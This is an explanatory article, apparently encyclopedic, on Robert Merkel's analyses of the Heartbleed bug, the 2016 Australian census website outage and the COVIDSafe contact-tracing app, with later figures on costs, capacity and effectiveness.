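In his experiments, Merkel mostly used small programs with known faults. He has also written for general readers about large systems that failed in use, drawing on information that was public before any investigation had reported. His articles for The Conversation on the Heartbleed bug and the 2016 Australian census do not discuss AI. He may also be the Robert Merkel who co-wrote two analyses of the COVIDSafe app.

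### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts data sent over the internet and lets a computer prove which organisation it belongs to. On New Year's Eve 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a German contributor to the project, added a feature called heartbeats. Computers drop a connection that has been silent for too long, and a heartbeat is a short message that one of them can send to keep it open. The message contains arbitrary text, called the payload, and a number giving the payload's length. The other computer sends the same text back.

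Seggelmann's code did not check that a message's stated length matched its actual length. Merkel gives the example of a message with the payload "12345" and a stated length of 50,000 characters. The receiving computer replies with 50,000 characters from its memory, starting with the five that arrived. The other 49,995 are whatever was stored next to them, which could include passwords or the private key that identifies the organisation. An attacker with that key can impersonate the organisation and decode its messages, including ones recorded earlier.

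The faulty code went out in a 2012 release and stayed in the software until Google's security team and Codenomicon, an internet security company, found it almost simultaneously in 2014. The developers only had to add the missing checks, but system administrators then had to install the new version on millions of computers and replace their keys. Merkel expected the cost in people's time to reach hundreds of millions of dollars, even if no criminal had used the bug. There was no evidence of criminal use when he wrote on 11 April 2014.

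Any heartbeat message that overstates the length of its payload triggers Heartbleed, so if a tester chose the stated and true lengths at random, about half the messages would trigger the failure. But ordinary programs state the right length, so everyday use almost never exposed the bug. The failure is also easy to miss, because the computer usually keeps running and sends a reply of the requested length. A tester has to compare the reply with the original payload to detect it.

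Programmers had been making this kind of mistake since the 1970s. OpenSSL's developers wrote it in C, a fast language that relies on programmers to prevent such errors. Merkel saw merit in two common proposals: using languages that make the mistake less likely, and having experts review every change to OpenSSL much more thoroughly. However, he thought the underlying problem was "a massive failure of risk analysis".

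He attributed some of that failure to OpenSSL's design, which favoured speed over security, but was reluctant to criticise the volunteers too harshly. He mainly blamed the organisations that relied on their work. Anyone could look up who developed OpenSSL, in what language and by what process, and the consequences of a serious flaw were also obvious. Large companies could have paid for a more secure replacement or for better auditing and testing. They did neither, and Merkel thought the resulting losses probably far exceeded what prevention would have cost.

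The companies may have understood the risk and still had reason not to pay for an audit. OpenSSL is free, so a company that funded one would have paid the whole cost while its competitors benefited equally. If so, the problem was partly a lack of coordination, and the companies needed a way to share the cost.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, set up a shared fund that same month. OpenSSL was the first project under consideration, according to the foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first grants and five more backers on 29 May. According to eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*, OpenSSL got money for two full-time developers and a code audit, though the foundation did not disclose the amounts. The fund also supported OpenSSH,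 a tool for secure remote access, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step.

eWeek (2015) reported that by 2015 the fund had raised about $5.5 million for the next three years from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Even if Heartbleed cost only $200 million, the fund's total was less than 3% of the damage, and it covered other projects too. The comparison supports Merkel's view that prevention would have been cheaper, but nobody can say whether an audit on that budget would have found the bug in time.

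### The 2016 census

On the evening of 9 August 2016, Australia's online census site went down while millions of households were due to complete the census. The site stayed closed for more than 40 hours. IBM had written and hosted it for the Australian Bureau of Statistics. The bureau blamed a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests so that real users can't get through.

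In *Census website cracks after 'malicious' attack by hackers*, an article for The Conversation, Merkel argued that the bureau should have anticipated such an attack, especially from privacy activists. He also pointed out that an attack looks the same to the computers as an unexpectedly large number of users, and so asked whether the site could have coped with the census itself.

The bureau had said the site could take 1,000,000 forms an hour. Merkel started from the 18 million people in Australia's eastern states, or about 7 million households. If half of those households submitted their forms between 7 pm and 9 pm, the site would receive 3.5 million forms in two hours, or 1.75 million an hour. That is 75% above the stated capacity, and traffic could peak even higher when popular television programmes ended.

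Merkel found it "almost incredible" that the planners could have made such an error, and he did not present this as a diagnosis. He quoted an assurance from the bureau's Chris Libreri that it had tested the site for eight hours at 150% of the expected load. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that half the households would submit in those two hours. At the stated capacity, the site could take 2 million forms in that time, so more than about 29% of the 7 million households would overload it.

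Part of the estimate can be checked against later figures. A Senate committee investigated the failure. The Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census* states that the site had processed over 1.8 million forms by about 7 pm and was receiving 7,167 a minute. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2016 Census Overview* puts the total before the outage at 2.2 million. The site became unavailable at 7.33 pm, so these rounded totals imply that about 400,000 forms arrived in the last 33 minutes.

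| | Forms per hour |
|---|---|
| Merkel's estimate for 7 pm to 9 pm | 1,750,000 |
| Stated capacity | 1,000,000 |
| Average from 7 pm to the outage, from the rounded totals | about 730,000 |
| Rate at about 7 pm | 430,000 |

The bureau says submissions stayed within its expectations and the site's capacity, and that people filling in the form did not cause the failure. The committee gives the same account. But the site went down little more than a quarter of the way into Merkel's two-hour window, while demand was still growing, so nobody knows how high demand would have gone.

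Merkel's assumption of one half was probably too high. The bureau eventually received 4.9 million online forms from the whole country, 1.8 million of them by 7 pm. The remaining forms, about 3.1 million, were fewer than the 3.5 million he had assumed would arrive from the eastern states alone in two hours. The online total might have been higher without the outage, which may have led some households to switch to paper. The site would still have reached its limit if 2 million of the remaining forms had arrived by 9 pm, so it is unclear from these figures whether it would have coped.

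Demand did overwhelm the census telephone service. The bureau had forecast 1.6 million calls. By 8 September people had made 3.2 million attempts to get through, and staff had answered 1.1 million. The website's failure added to the calls, but the bureau acknowledged other causes of the excess demand, including public worry about fines.

The committee attributed the website's failure to a small attack and a series of mistakes in dealing with it:

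1. IBM's main defence was to have its two internet providers, Telstra and Nextgen, block traffic from abroad. Some attack traffic still got through and filled the memory of a router, a device that directs traffic to the site.
2. IBM restarted its routers, but the one on the Telstra link did not reload its settings. That left only the Nextgen link, which was full of attack traffic.
3. A monitoring screen displayed several minutes of data as if it covered 60 seconds, which looked like a surge of outgoing traffic. Some IBM staff feared that somebody was stealing census data, and the bureau decided to keep the public out.

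IBM was ready to reopen the site at about 10.30 that night, but the bureau checked its security first and reopened it at 2.29 pm on 11 August. Everyone who gave evidence agreed that no personal data had leaked. The committee couldn't determine whether IBM or its internet providers were at fault for the failed blocking. In its overview, the bureau still describes the router problem as a hardware failure, but the committee found that IBM had configured the router incorrectly.

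Merkel's criticism of the preparation for attacks is better supported than his doubts about capacity. The bureau had hired outside companies to test the site under load and review its code, but let IBM test its own defence against attacks. IBM had also only simulated a router failure, and it told the committee that switching the router off and on would have revealed the fault. The committee called the lack of independent testing a significant oversight and recommended that the bureau take a more active part in checking the 2021 site.

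The similarity he noted between attacks and crowds was also one reason IBM had turned down a protection service from Nextgen before the census. The service might have mistaken the rush on census night for an attack. It also needed four weeks to learn the site's normal traffic, and IBM said traffic in the weeks before the census was nothing like traffic on the night. The site nevertheless used Nextgen's service after reopening.

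Merkel complained more broadly that the census was a "Big Bang deployment", in which an organisation launches a large system all at once and needs it to work the first time. He compared it with the US government's healthcare.gov and the Queensland Health payroll system that failed in 2010, and added that the lessons for supporters of online voting should be clear. IBM's difficulty with Nextgen's service illustrates the problem, because IBM could not practise on realistic traffic beforehand. But the census had offered an online form since 2006, and IBM could have found the router fault without any public users.

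### The COVIDSafe analyses

The Australian government launched the COVIDSafe app on 26 April 2020 to help health officials find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones running the app exchanged temporary identifiers over Bluetooth and stored the ones they received. A user who tested positive could upload the stored identifiers to a central database, where the government's server matched them to users.

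Within days, Chris Culnane, Eleanor McMurtry, Robert Merkel and Vanessa Teague analysed the Android version and published *Tracing the challenges of COVIDSafe*. Culnane was an independent security researcher, McMurtry a master's student at the University of Melbourne and Teague a cryptographer at the Australian National University. The Register's *Australian contact-tracing app leaks telling info and increases chances of third-party tracking* describes Merkel as a developer, and Australian Times includes him among four "cybersecurity experts". Neither mentions Monash or software testing, so it is unconfirmed whether he is the Monash lecturer.

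The four authors had three main objections to the design. The first was that a phone kept the same identifier for two hours, which made it easier for other people to track its owner. A smart speaker or other Bluetooth device in someone's home could record the identifier before they went out, and devices in a shopping centre that shared records with it could then recognise the phone. Singapore's TraceTogether app, on which the government had based COVIDSafe, changed its identifiers every 15 minutes. A phone also accepted a new identifier only while the app was running, so the government could tell when a user had switched it off.

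The second objection was that the app sent the phone's exact model to nearby users without encryption. A model name can't identify a stranger, but a controlling partner with access to somebody's phone could check its log for the model a particular friend used, to help confirm a suspicion that the two had met. If several friends had been at the same meeting, the combination of models would be stronger evidence.

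The third was that users had to upload either everything or nothing. Someone who wanted to warn strangers on a train also had to give the government a detailed record of that day's contacts with family and friends, unless they had remembered to stop the app at those times. The authors saw serious privacy problems mainly for people who regarded the central authority as an adversary, and did not consider the app an immediate danger to its users.

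They had also noticed that some identifiers lasted up to eight hours. *The COVIDSafe App* (Mussared and McMurtry, 2020) credits the four with being the first to describe, on 27 April, a fault that stopped iPhones from changing identifiers properly. Other developers found the cause on 21 May and suggested a fix. The fault affected contact tracing as well as privacy, because the server was supposed to reject encounters with expired identifiers.

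Merkel, McMurtry and Teague also wrote *The missing server code, and why it matters*. The government released the app's source code on 8 May 2020, but not the code for the server that decrypted and sorted the contacts. Mussared and McMurtry argued that without the server code, nobody outside the government could verify that it was following its own privacy policy. They added that researchers had previously found insecure cryptography in state government systems by reading the code.

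The Digital Transformation Agency, which managed the app, replied that it was withholding the server code to protect Australians' privacy. Teague responded, "If it isn't broken, they don't need to keep it secret," Sadler reported in *App server code needed for transparency*. She wanted outside specialists to be able to find bugs in the server, as they were already doing with the app's use of Bluetooth. Publishing the code would have allowed this, though it would not have proved that the government's server was running that code.

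In September the government announced changes that dealt with two of the three objections. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key COVIDSafe improvements enhance and protect your privacy* (2020), the data phones exchanged now changed every 7.5 minutes, and only the server could read the phone model. The agency thanked academics and the technology community but did not say who had prompted which change. Users who agreed to an upload still sent all the encounters from the previous 21 days.

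The agency also published a 28-page description of the app's cryptography. In *DTA releases COVIDSafe encryption details*, Teague told Sadler that the description was better than nothing but still gave no detail about the server. It did confirm that decryption happened on the Amazon-hosted server, not at the state health departments. Teague concluded that only rules and procedures prevented federal authorities or Amazon from reading the contacts.

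### Whether COVIDSafe was safe and useful

Researchers at the University of Adelaide took a more favourable view after examining 34 Android contact-tracing apps with colleagues elsewhere. In *Australia's COVIDSafe app among safest in the world*, the university praised developers for continually improving COVIDSafe's security, including by encrypting the records on the phone. One of the researchers, Damith Ranasinghe, said everyone in Australia should be using the app.

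The researchers later gave InnovationAus a more qualified account, saying that COVIDSafe was among the best of the centralised apps, which send contacts to a government server, but that decentralised apps generally gave better privacy because they kept contacts on users' phones. The study also listed several kinds of attack that COVIDSafe was vulnerable to at the time. A minister nevertheless described it as the most secure of all 34 apps. The ranking is consistent with the April analysis, since an app can have defects and still be better than most others. The researchers had not studied whether COVIDSafe helped to find contacts.

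Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2022) evaluated that question in *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers*. They studied all 619 cases in New South Wales among people over 12 between May and November 2020. Only 22% of these people were using the app, about half the rate among the general public. Contact tracers could use the app's data in 32 cases.

For those 32 people, the app registered 205 close contacts, of whom tracers could confirm 79, or 39%. The false contacts included neighbours in separate flats and people waiting in separate cars at testing clinics. Tracers already knew about 62 of the 79, and none of the 17 the app added became infected. Conventional tracing found more than 25,300 close contacts in the same period.

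Vogt and colleagues report that the app detected only 15% of the close contacts found by conventional tracing. This must refer to the cases with usable app data, because 15% of all 25,300 would be nearly 3,800 people. Tracers told the researchers that the app seemed to miss contacts unless it was open and that checking its false contacts took a lot of time. With more cases, that work could have overwhelmed them.

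Singapore's TraceTogether app also did badly in a small test. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness of digital contact tracing interventions for COVID-19* describes a ten-day hospital study of 18 physicians in which the app detected none of the contacts shown in medical records, while a wearable tag detected 96.9%. The tag wasn't practical across a whole community.

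The evaluation strengthens the privacy analysis's objections, because users were accepting the privacy risks for very little benefit. The privacy analysis had not tried to measure how well COVIDSafe found contacts. According to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023), the app had gained over 7.9 million registrations by 16 August 2022, when a new government shut it down. In the department's *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted* (2022), the health minister, Mark Butler, said that the app had cost more than $21 million and found only two positive cases that would otherwise have gone undetected.
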